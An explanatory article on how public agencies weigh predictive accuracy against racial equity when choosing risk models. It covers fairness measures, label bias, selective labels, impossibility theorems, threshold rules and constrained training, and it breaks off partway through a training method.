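# Balancing predictive accuracy and racial equity when governments choose machine-learning models

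## What an agency decides when it chooses a model

Public agencies use predictive models to help decide whom to assist, inspect, audit or detain. Such a model is a statistical rule that uses an agency's records about a person (age, past cases, earlier contact with services) to produce a score, which estimates how likely some future event is for that person. Judges see such scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and outreach teams use them to decide whom to contact first. Over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 count that Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

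An agency normally wants the model that predicts best, but that model often serves racial groups unequally. It may miss more of the people who need help in one group than in another, or wrongly flag people in one group more often. The agency can sometimes shrink the gap by picking a different model or using the scores differently, though it may lose some accuracy. Researchers, courts and agencies have argued for about a decade over how large that loss is and when an agency should accept it.

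### From a label to a list of names

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office handles misdemeanour cases, and one of its units wanted to do more to help people who were repeatedly charged with minor offences. The unit proposed preparing social-service plans for these people in advance, so that prosecutors could offer them treatment or diversion instead of an ordinary sentence if they were charged again. Each plan takes staff time, and 150 seemed manageable. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) describe how they helped the office choose the 150 people.

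They began with the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and defined it as at least one new jail booking or City Attorney case within the next six months. Someone has to choose the event, the time window and the population, and these choices can vary. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) used a jail booking within twelve months as the label for a mental-health outreach programme in Johnson County, Kansas. The population was residents with a history of mental-health need who had left jail in the past three years.

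The Los Angeles records ran from 1995 to 2017 and had no common identifier, so the team first linked 2.5 million cases to 1.5 million people by name, birth date and address. It kept only people with more than one earlier case or booking. It then used the records to build inputs such as the number, type and recency of past charges and age at first arrest. Finally, it trained many candidate models, including logistic regressions, single decision trees and random forests (which average many decision trees), each under a range of settings.

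To compare the candidates, the team trained each model on records up to a given date, scored everyone as of that date, and checked the scores against the following six months. It repeated this at six-month steps from January 2012 to January 2017. A test that mixes old and new records at random is easier to pass, because information from the future can leak into the training data and because the mixing hides the effect of changes in policing and charging. For many candidates, 70 to 80% of the 150 people with the highest scores had a new case or booking. The team chose a random forest that performed consistently well. In the first half of 2017, 109 of its 150 people (73%) had a new case or booking, against 4.4% of all 415,614 people in the pool. For the second half of that year, the team made its predictions before it had the outcomes, and 104 of the 150 (69%) had a new case or booking.

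Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when many models have nearly equal accuracy. Two models that predict equally well overall can still treat groups differently, which gives the agency a real choice between them.

The last step turns scores into decisions. An agency can set a threshold and act on everyone who scores above it, as a court might when it recommends detention. If it has only k places, it can instead take the k highest scorers, which is called top-k selection. The Los Angeles office used top-k selection with k = 150.

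Many agencies lack the data or staff to go through these steps, so they buy a finished model instead. They then depend on tests that somebody else ran on a different population. Liu, Raji and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. When outsiders tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

### One model, two groups

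The standard measures are easiest to understand with a small invented example. Suppose a county has 100 places in an outreach programme for people who have left jail. Within a year, 200 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 500 people in group B will return to jail. The base rate, the share of a group with the outcome, is 20% in A and 40% in B. The county's most accurate candidate model picks 60 people from A and 40 from B.

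| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Will return to jail | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Selected | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Selected and will return | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Selected but will not return | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Will return but not selected | 154 | 170 | 324 |
| Selection rate | 6% | 8% | 6.7% |
| Precision | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Recall | 23% | 15% | 19% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

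Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome, in this case 76 of 100. Selecting people at random would give about 27. When the number of places is fixed, precision is the natural measure of accuracy because each additional correct pick raises it by the same amount.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, here 76 of 400, or 19%. Even a perfect model could reach only 25%, because there are 100 places for 400 people. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 81%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model selects, here 24 of 1,100. Error-rate balance, or equalised odds, means that both error rates are equal across groups, and this model does not have it.

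A model is calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in each group. For example, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should return, whether they are in group A or group B. The nearly equal precision in the example (77% and 75%) is consistent with calibration but does not establish it, because precision combines everyone above the cut-off, whatever their score.

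A disparity is the ratio or difference between two groups on one measure, which has to be stated because different measures can favor different groups. In the example, B does better on selection rate, since the model selects 8% of B's members and 6% of A's. B does worse on recall, since outreach reaches 15% of the people in B who will return and 23% of those in A, a gap of 8 points or a ratio of about 1.5. B makes up a third of the population, holds 40% of the places, and accounts for half of the people who will return. An official who compares places with population would conclude that A gets too few, while one who compares places with need would conclude that B does, and both would have calculated correctly. One possible cause is that the records carry less useful information about B's members, so fewer of them get very high scores. Calibration and error-rate balance can also conflict,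 because an imperfect model cannot in general have both when base rates differ.

### Missed people and wrongly flagged people

Which measure deserves attention depends on whether the decision is assistive, giving the people selected a benefit, or punitive, imposing a burden on them.

In the outreach programme, the 24 people selected in error took up some staff time, but the 324 people the model missed went without help. The important errors are therefore the false negatives, and recall is the measure to compare. Wrong selections were even less harmful in Los Angeles, where a plan took effect only if the person came back on a new case. Rodolfa and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, and for a small assistive programme it leads to recall. They rejected an alternative, the share of *unselected* people who go on to have the outcome, because in small programmes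 it hardly depends on the model, as the example shows. That share is 16% in A and 37% in B, close to the base rates of 20% and 40%, and no allocation of the 100 places would make the two figures equal.

Now suppose that a court uses the same scores to detain the same 100 people. The 24 who would not have come back now have a grievance, so the relevant measure is the false positive rate, which is 1.8% in A and 3.3% in B. A member of B who would have stayed out of trouble is nearly twice as likely to be detained needlessly as a similar member of A. B's higher selection rate, which looked like an advantage when the county was offering help, is now a disadvantage. In 2016, ProPublica reported a similar gap for COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Its false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly double that for white defendants, although its precision was similar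 for both groups.

An intervention can be both assistive and punitive. A housing inspection, for example, burdens the landlord and protects the tenant. Good intentions also do not guarantee that a programme helps. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that their whole fairness analysis assumes that the plans benefit the people who get them, and say that the office should keep testing this assumption.

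### When the label is not what the agency cares about

All the figures above depend on the assumption that the label is accurate. But a label is an official's entry, which can differ from the fact of interest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) call this label bias in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. For example, courts care about future crime but have data on arrests, and hospitals care about illness but have data on spending.

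The choice of what a model predicts can greatly affect who gets help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that health systems used to pick patients for extra help. The model predicted health costs, which are a distorted measure of need because access to care is unequal. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

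The true outcome is much harder to observe with crime. As Fogliato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, a racial gap in rearrest can come from different involvement in crime or from different enforcement, and rearrest figures alone do not separate the two. Suppose the county in the running example cares about reoffending, and police catch 40% of the people who reoffend in A and 80% in B. The 200 returns in each group then come from 500 reoffenders in A and 250 in B. Those are half of each group, so the twofold gap in base rates would come entirely from enforcement.

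How unequal enforcement is depends on the offence. The cleanest measurement is for speeding, where researchers can observe the behaviour itself. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) used the phone locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida and found that police were 24 to 33% more likely to cite minority drivers than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

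The pattern is different for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, and arrested white offenders at generally higher rates for robbery and assault. Low arrest rates in jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders explained most of that difference. The study cannot cover unreported crimes, but it shows that an agency should not assume it knows the direction of the bias in its label.

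*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how this affects risk scores. The team calculated four deployed scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same age band and sex with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people. The team then used national surveys to estimate how many offences of each type never led to an arrest, spread those offences over the sample, and matched people on their arrests and estimated offences combined. The gap rose to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. National surveys may fit Harris County badly, and the team had to assume who committed the unrecorded offences, so the larger figures only indicate how big the distortion could be.

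Label bias also affects estimates of what is lost by making a model fairer. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a fall in accuracy at predicting rearrest is a poor measure of what society loses. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the true loss is zero. Showing that would require reliable data on who commits crimes, which, as they note, do not exist.

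More data does not necessarily help either. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, and so is probably less likely to offend again, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better but may predict offending worse. Formally, let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the label, $X$ the inputs already in the model and $Z$ a candidate input that would enter linearly. If, among people with the same $X$, $Z$ correlates positively with $Y'$ and negatively with $Y$ (or the other way round), then leaving $Z$ out never increases the mean squared error in predicting $Y$, and generally reduces it. An agency can compute the correlation with $Y'$ from its records, but it usually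 has to assume the correlation with $Y$.

Sometimes the label is the outcome the agency cares about. The Los Angeles plans were for people who came back to that office for any reason, so a new case or booking was close to the right outcome to predict. The same scores would be a poor measure of criminality, and Rodolfa and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

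Past decisions also determine which outcomes are recorded. A court can observe whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge released that defendant, and a lender can observe repayment only on loans it made. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the agency wants to improve.

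Suppose judges had detained 100 of group B's 500 members, and 160 of the other 400 had returned. The group's base rate could then be anything from 32%, if none of the detained would have returned, to 52%, if all of them would. Recall and false positive rates would be uncertain for the same reason. A common shortcut is to train and test only on people with known outcomes. Coston and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that this can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, note that a tool may also look more accurate than it is if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

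New York City's courts assign bail judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses this variation to estimate misconduct risk for all defendants, including those who were detained. Using 595,186 cases before 268 judges, it measures how misconduct among released defendants changed as judges became more lenient, then extrapolates to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The prediction model built for the study would recommend release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A calculation on released defendants alone gave a figure 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had little effect on the measured disparity here. But New York released 73% of defendants, and a court that detains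 most people has far more missing outcomes. The effect on accuracy was also larger. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) reports that a redesigned model, which corrected for the missing outcomes and removed the racial gap in scores, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional one.

Assistive programmes have a similar problem. If a person finds work after a job-training course, the agency cannot tell from its records whether they would have found it without the course. The Los Angeles office avoided this problem because its plans took effect only after the outcome had occurred.

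### Why leaving race out is not enough

The New York model did not use race, ethnicity or gender as inputs, but it still produced the 7.9-point gap. A simpler regression model produced a gap of 6.7 points. The four scores that Zilka and colleagues examined do not use race either.

The usual explanation is that other inputs carry much of the same information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, gives geographic location as an example. For models that add up weighted inputs, Arnold and colleagues make the mechanism exact. Let $\Gamma_k$ be the difference between Black and white defendants on input $k$ when misconduct potential is the same, and let $\beta_k$ be the weight the model puts on that input. The racial gap in scores at equal misconduct potential is then

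$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k \beta_k .$$

Say that police and prosecutors pursued Black defendants harder in the past, so that among people who pose the same risk Black defendants have on average half a prior conviction more. If the model adds four points of risk per conviction, this one input raises their average score by two points, and race appears nowhere in the calculation. Inputs could in principle offset one another. In the New York data nearly all of them pushed the scores of Black defendants up, and a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. (Misconduct here includes a new arrest, so label bias may affect these figures as well.)

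Removing race from a model's inputs can make disparities worse, because a model that has race can sometimes learn patterns that hold in one group but not in another. When Lamba and colleagues removed the protected attribute in four policy problems, the effect on disparities varied in size and direction. An agency that stops collecting race altogether also cannot calculate recall or false positive rates by group, so it cannot tell whether its model has a disparity.

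## Theory: when accuracy and equity conflict

In the county example, the model's precision was almost the same in both groups, but its false positive rate was nearly twice as high in group B. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved that a better model usually can't fix this kind of disparity, because when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups. A related result concerns how much accuracy an agency loses when it requires equality on one measure. The proofs are not in dispute, but people disagree about whether their assumptions fit the decisions that agencies make.

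### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the false positive rate to precision, recall and the base rate in one equation, which takes only a few steps to derive. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, so that $pN$ of them will have the outcome. The number of correct selections is recall times $pN$. If precision is 75%, there is one wrong selection for every three correct ones, and in general there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong selections for each correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong selections, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who will not have the outcome gives

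$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{recall}.$$

If a model has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ, unless it makes no wrong selections or no correct ones. This follows from arithmetic on the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, so it holds for any type of model.

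In the county example, $p/(1-p)$ is 0.25 in group A and 0.67 in group B. If precision and recall were equal across the groups, B's false positive rate would therefore be 2.7 times A's. It is actually 1.9 times A's, mainly because the model's recall is lower in B. The same low recall hurts B when the county offers help.

Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS scores for 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so $p/(1-p)$ was 1.04 and 0.64. A score with 60% precision and 60% recall in both groups would wrongly flag 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. To make those two rates equal without changing precision, recall would have to be about 1.6 times as high for white defendants, for example 73% against 45%. COMPAS had roughly equal precision at every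 high-risk cut-off from 4 upwards, and unequal error rates at all of them. ProPublica and the company that sold COMPAS were therefore both right about the numbers, but with different reoffending rates, the score could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups.

Chouldechova's equation applies to decisions made at a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result about the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They ask for calibration in each group and for what they call balance. Balance means that people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not.

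The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated in a group, the group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of the people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of those with it. Then

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y).$$

Balance requires $x$, the average score of people who will not return to jail, and $y$, the average score of people who will, to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different return rates $p$, calibration and balance can both hold only when $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. Suppose that people who will return score 0.5 on average in both of the county's groups. Calibration then requires people who will not return to score 0.125 on average in A and 0.33 in B.

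Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This holds for any score, whether a judge estimates it or a computer calculates it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a later proof that extends the result by showing that no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together when base rates differ.

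How far a model has to miss depends on how accurate it is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They add up the miscalibration between groups and the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome, giving more weight to places where both groups are well represented. The total always satisfies

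$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{imbalance} = \text{mean squared error}\times(s_1 - s_0),$$

where $s_1$ is one group's share of the people with the outcome and $s_0$ is its share of the people without it. In the county example, B makes up 50% of those who will return and 27% of those who will not, a difference of 0.23. A model with a mean squared error of 0.15 has a total of 0.034 to distribute between the two kinds of unfairness. Cutting the error to 0.12 reduces the total to 0.027.

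An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only convert one kind of unfairness into another, and one that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This holds for the total, but an agency usually cares about one component, such as the gap among people who need help, which can widen even as accuracy improves. The total can also be small when individual gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

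An agency can get round the incompatibility in two ways, both of which change the problem. It can sometimes keep its scores calibrated and impose equal error rates only on the decisions it bases on them, though by Chouldechova's equation precision will then differ between the groups. The other way is to stop treating base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly in response to how the authorities classify them, and finds that equal precision and equal error rates can then coexist. The same equation implies that base rates must then end up equal, unless prediction is perfect or the classification rule catches nobody. This possibility is interesting for deterrence but offers little help to an outreach team choosing whom to phone this month.

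### One threshold or several

The results so far set one kind of equity against another. The main result on what equity costs in accuracy comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, who studied pretrial detention. They suppose that detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime brings a benefit of 1, and that detaining anyone at all costs $c$. If $c$ is 0.3, detaining ten people is worthwhile when it prevents more than three violent crimes. Let $r(X)$ be the probability that a defendant with recorded characteristics $X$ will commit a violent crime if released, and let $d(X)$ be 1 if the court detains that defendant and 0 if not. The average net benefit is

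$$u = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d(X)\,\big(r(X)-c\big)\,\big].$$

Detaining a person changes the net benefit by $r(X)-c$, which is positive only when the person's risk, $r(X)$, exceeds $c$. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is above $c$ and nobody whose risk is below it. Race does not affect the threshold, because every detention counts as the same loss and every prevented crime as the same gain, whoever the defendant is.

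If the court must detain the same share of each group, it does best to detain the riskiest members of each, whatever that share is. A group with more high-risk members then needs a higher risk cut-off.

Requiring equal false positive rates across groups also leads to a risk cut-off within each group. Suppose a court detains some low-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group. Releasing ten detainees with a 10% risk avoids nine needless detentions. The court can then detain 18 people with a 50% risk, nine of them needlessly, and the false positive rate is unchanged. The court has now prevented nine crimes instead of one. Swaps like this improve any rule that is not a simple cut-off within each group. The cut-offs can differ between groups, and in practice they almost always do.

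The loss comes from people whose risk falls between the old threshold and the new ones. Each changed decision adds a loss equal to the difference between that person's risk and $c$. Suppose $c$ is 30%, and that to equalise detention rates the court moves to a threshold of 40% for group B and 20% for group A. It releases 50 more people from B, with an average risk of 35%, and detains 50 more from A, with an average risk of 25%. The number of people in detention stays the same, but the expected number of violent crimes rises by 50 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 5.

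The first steps towards equality add little crime, because they affect people whose risk is close to $c$, for whom release and detention were almost equally good choices. If the court moves its thresholds only half as far, to 35% and 25%, and people are spread evenly over these risks, it releases 25 people with an average risk of 32.5% and detains 25 with an average risk of 27.5%. The expected increase is 1.25 crimes, a quarter of the earlier figure. So proving that the increase is above zero reveals little about its size, which depends on how many people lie between the thresholds and how far apart the thresholds have to be. For Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalizing false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 7%.

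The same reasoning holds when the number of places is fixed, as in top-k selection. The common threshold is then the score at which the places run out, and an equal-share rule replaces some people just above that score with people just below it.

This conflict would remain even if both groups had the same base rate, although the one that Kleinberg and colleagues found would disappear. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the extremes. If the court sets a high risk threshold for detention, it detains a larger share of the group with the wider spread, so detention rates and false positive rates differ even though the court holds everyone to the same standard.

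Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard that common standard as a form of equality in its own right. This is a serious argument for a single threshold, but it assumes that the scores make good use of the available information. The researchers show how a dishonest official could exploit that assumption. Suppose 20% of each group would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' arrests and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants.

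The theorem also assumes that only immediate costs and benefits count, so it leaves out what detention does to a family or to public trust in the courts. It treats all violent crimes as equally serious and every detention as equally costly, though the authors say relaxing these two assumptions would not change the results much. Finally, it takes $r(X)$ to be the true risk of the outcome the court cares about, and most of the objections concern this assumption.

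### The accuracy-fairness frontier

A strict parity constraint is only one of many possible compromises between accuracy and equity. The accuracy-fairness frontier is the set of models for which no alternative improves accuracy or equity without worsening the other. A model off the frontier is a bad choice whatever the agency's values, because some alternative is at least as good on both and better on one.

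Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out what shapes the frontier can take. They describe each rule by its error rate in each of two groups. One rule beats another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap between the groups is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The frontier consists of the achievable pairs of error rates that no other achievable pair beats. An official who wants the lowest total error will probably choose a different point on it from one who wants the smallest gap.

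The shape depends on whether the inputs are "group-balanced" or "group-skewed". Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the rule that is best for it. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best rules.

Skew tends to arise when the records are more informative about one group. In a simple example from Liang and colleagues, half the members of each group have the outcome, and the only input is a high or low score. The best rule for both groups is to predict the outcome only for people with a high score, but it is wrong for 25% of the Red group and 33% of the Blue group. Without using group membership, an agency can narrow this gap only by ignoring the score some of the time. If it tosses a coin for half of all cases, the error rates rise to 37.5% and 41.7%, which narrows the gap from about 8 percentage points to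 about 4 but leaves both groups worse off.

Officials face a different choice when inputs are group-balanced. Suppose a lender knows how often people change address. Frequent moves might be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. A rule that interprets moves correctly for one group will therefore be wrong for the other. The frontier then runs from the best rule for one group to the best rule for the other, and every step along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Liang and colleagues prove that with inputs like these, raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap is never justified, however much weight an official puts on equality.

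If the model may use group membership, the worse-off group always gets the lowest error that the data allow. In the Red and Blue example, the agency could close the gap by ignoring the score for a third of Red's members, but this would only raise Red's error to 33% without lowering Blue's, which is already 33%. The lasting remedy for skewed inputs is better information about the group that the records describe poorly.

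Liang and colleagues also consider an official who controls only the inputs, while somebody else uses them to build the most accurate model. If the other inputs are group-balanced, banning the use of group membership is a mistake by any standard that values accuracy and equality. If they are skewed, a ban can be the right choice for some officials. When the model may use group membership, completely removing any other useful input is always a mistake, because the official could do better by making that input less precise.

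### Disputes over the assumptions

One group of critics argues that the label does not measure what the agency cares about. The theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues favours a single threshold on true risk, which can require different thresholds for different groups when the score is based on a mismeasured risk. In the earlier example, police catch 40% of the people who reoffend in group A and 80% in group B. If these rates hold at every level of risk, someone in A with a 20% chance of rearrest and someone in B with a 40% chance are equally likely to reoffend, at 50%. A court that wants to detain people above that level should therefore set its threshold on the rearrest score at 20% in A and 40% in B. A single threshold on that score would predict reoffending less accurately and be harsher on B.

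Supporters of the single threshold accept this and say the remedy is a better label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Sharad Goel, who helped prove the 2017 theorem, gives an example from diabetes screening. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses understates the risk for all patients, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they have less access to doctors. Adding blood test results from a national survey that tested all its participants fixes much of the problem without a parity constraint.

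Crime has no equivalent of the blood test, so this answer is less useful where the dispute is sharpest. Still, a parity constraint is a crude substitute for a better label. The right thresholds in the policing example came from the two catch rates, and a rule that equalises detention or false positive rates would produce them only by chance. Such a rule could even move the thresholds in the wrong direction for offences such as robbery and assault, where the 16-state study found generally higher arrest rates for white offenders. The incompatibility results hold for whatever label the agency uses, but a bad label weakens the case for caring about calibration to it.

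A second objection is that the theorems compare ideal rules, while real agencies often use models that are far from ideal and can improve accuracy and equity together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, find that this is possible in property tax assessment, using 26 million home sales in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Assessors often know little about a house beyond basics such as its size and age, so their estimates are too close to the local average. As a result, they overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, and the owners of cheap houses, who are disproportionately non-white, pay too much tax.

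In simulated property assessments, adding information about each property usually made the estimates more accurate, and gains in accuracy came with a fairer distribution of tax more than 99% of the time. But greater accuracy does not mathematically guarantee greater fairness. Smith and colleagues show that if two models have the same average error, the more accurate one is always fairer if its estimates are also more spread out, but it can be less fair if they are less spread out. Their main measure of fairness compares cheap and expensive houses, so it captures differences between racial groups only indirectly.

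There seems to be plenty of room for improvement of this kind. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. The most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well. Model multiplicity is a related reason for optimism. But neither point contradicts the theorems. An agency that has made all the improvements that involve no trade-off will face the conflict, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether property assessment ever reaches that point.

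Cofone (2025) makes the broadest objection, arguing in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off. Cofone relies partly on model multiplicity but mainly on the label problem, extending the earlier point about rearrest to all kinds of labels. On this view, a trade-off exists only if the definition of fairness does not refer to accuracy, the label closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about, and the label is unbiased.

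Cofone's example of a real trade-off is a model that detects skin cancer from images. Biopsies provide reliable labels, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. Forcing the model to report cancer equally often in all groups would make it miss cancers or lead to needless biopsies.

The conditions about the label are sound, and they usefully require anyone who says that fairness would reduce accuracy too much to show first that the label is a good one. But the first condition is wrong, because error rates can be equal without being low, so pursuing equal rates can reduce accuracy. Cofone reasons that it cannot, since equal error rates are themselves a matter of accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved their result for equal false positive rates as well as for equal detention rates, and in the Red and Blue example the agency equalises errors by making predictions for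 Red worse.

Without that condition, trade-offs are less rare than Cofone suggests. If an agency's label fits its purpose as well as the one in Los Angeles did, and equalizing recall lowers precision, the agency cannot attribute the loss to the label. Cofone concedes in a footnote that when the label is biased, a fairness adjustment could correct too little or too much. The argument refutes the claim that fairness *must* reduce accuracy in predicting what matters, but it doesn't establish whether fairness does so in any particular case.

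### Constraints that leave every group worse off

By contrast, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that common fairness constraints can harm members of every group, including the groups they are supposed to protect. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 US adults from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, since below that level the cost and inconvenience outweigh the expected benefit. Screening everyone above 1.5% produces unequal screening rates because the groups' risks differ, and equalising the rates requires different thresholds for different groups.

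| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share screened at a 1.5% threshold | 76% | 93% |
| Share of diabetes cases missed at a 1.5% threshold | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Threshold that equalises screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Threshold that equalises the share of cases missed | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Under either constraint, white patients with a risk between about 1% and 1.5% undergo screening that is not worthwhile for them, Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% miss screening that would help them, and no other group benefits. Equalising the share of missed cases brings it to 0.7% in both groups, which means missing several times as many cases among Asian patients as before.

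Leaving race and ethnicity out of the model similarly makes it overestimate risk for white patients and underestimate it for other patients. About 9% of white patients would get screening they do not need, and nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss screening they need.

Whether this example counts against the constraints depends on their purpose. If equal rates are meant to improve the lives of a disadvantaged group, the example is a strong reason to drop them in this case. Someone who thinks that treating patients differently by race is wrong in itself, or that it encourages belief in innate racial differences, could still prefer the model without race despite its worse medical results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider both positions defensible, but want people who choose a constraint to acknowledge the harm it causes.

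The diabetes example has two features that many agency decisions lack. The number of screenings is unlimited, so screening one patient never takes a place from another, and the patient who bears the burden of a screening also receives the benefit. In detention, by contrast, a defendant with a 35% risk benefits from a 40% threshold, but that threshold harms possible victims and the lower-risk defendants whom the court detains instead. A parity constraint on detention moves harm from some people to others, so the diabetes result does not apply.

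Redistributing a scarce benefit also leaves some people better off and others worse off. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average and their rides cost more. The most efficient plan gets 730 extra people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides lowers the total to 710, and more white residents lose a ride than Black residents gain one. The city can use the theory to find the best plan that gives each group half of the rides, but the theory can't determine whether the change is worth 20 missed court dates.

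## Methods for building the trade-off into model selection

An agency can trade some accuracy for smaller disparities when it trains a model, chooses among trained models, or turns scores into a list of names. All of these methods require data on race for the people in past records, and some also require it for each person the agency is currently scoring.

### Constraints during training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest loss, which is a measure of prediction error averaged over past records. Constrained training looks for the smallest loss among models whose disparity stays within a limit ε. If the disparity is the gap in recall between two groups, the problem is

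$$\min_h\ \text{loss}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\text{recall}_A(h)-\text{recall}_B(h)\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

With ε = 0 the groups must have equal recall, and with ε = 0.05 their recall may differ by five percentage points.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, show how to solve problems like this with ordinary training software. They replace the limit with a price λ on each unit of disparity above ε. If group A has the higher recall, the quantity to minimise becomes

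$$\text{error rate}+\lambda\,\big(\text{recall}_A-\text{recall}_B-\varepsilon\big).$$

A government can build the trade-off into training by changing how much each mistake counts. In the county example, one mistake adds 1/1,500 to the error rate, and one more correct selection in B narrows the recall gap by 1/200. If the county will accept up to 0.04 points of added error rate to narrow the recall gap by one point, then narrowing it by 1/200 is worth as much as avoiding 0.3 mistakes. The county can therefore train a model in the usual way, but count each missed person in B who will return as 1.3 mistakes and each such person in A as 0.7. Common training software accepts such weights.

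Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the method finds it by repetition:

1. Train a model with the weights that the current price implies.
2. Measure the model's disparity on the training records. Raise the price if the disparity is above the limit, and lower it if there is room to spare.
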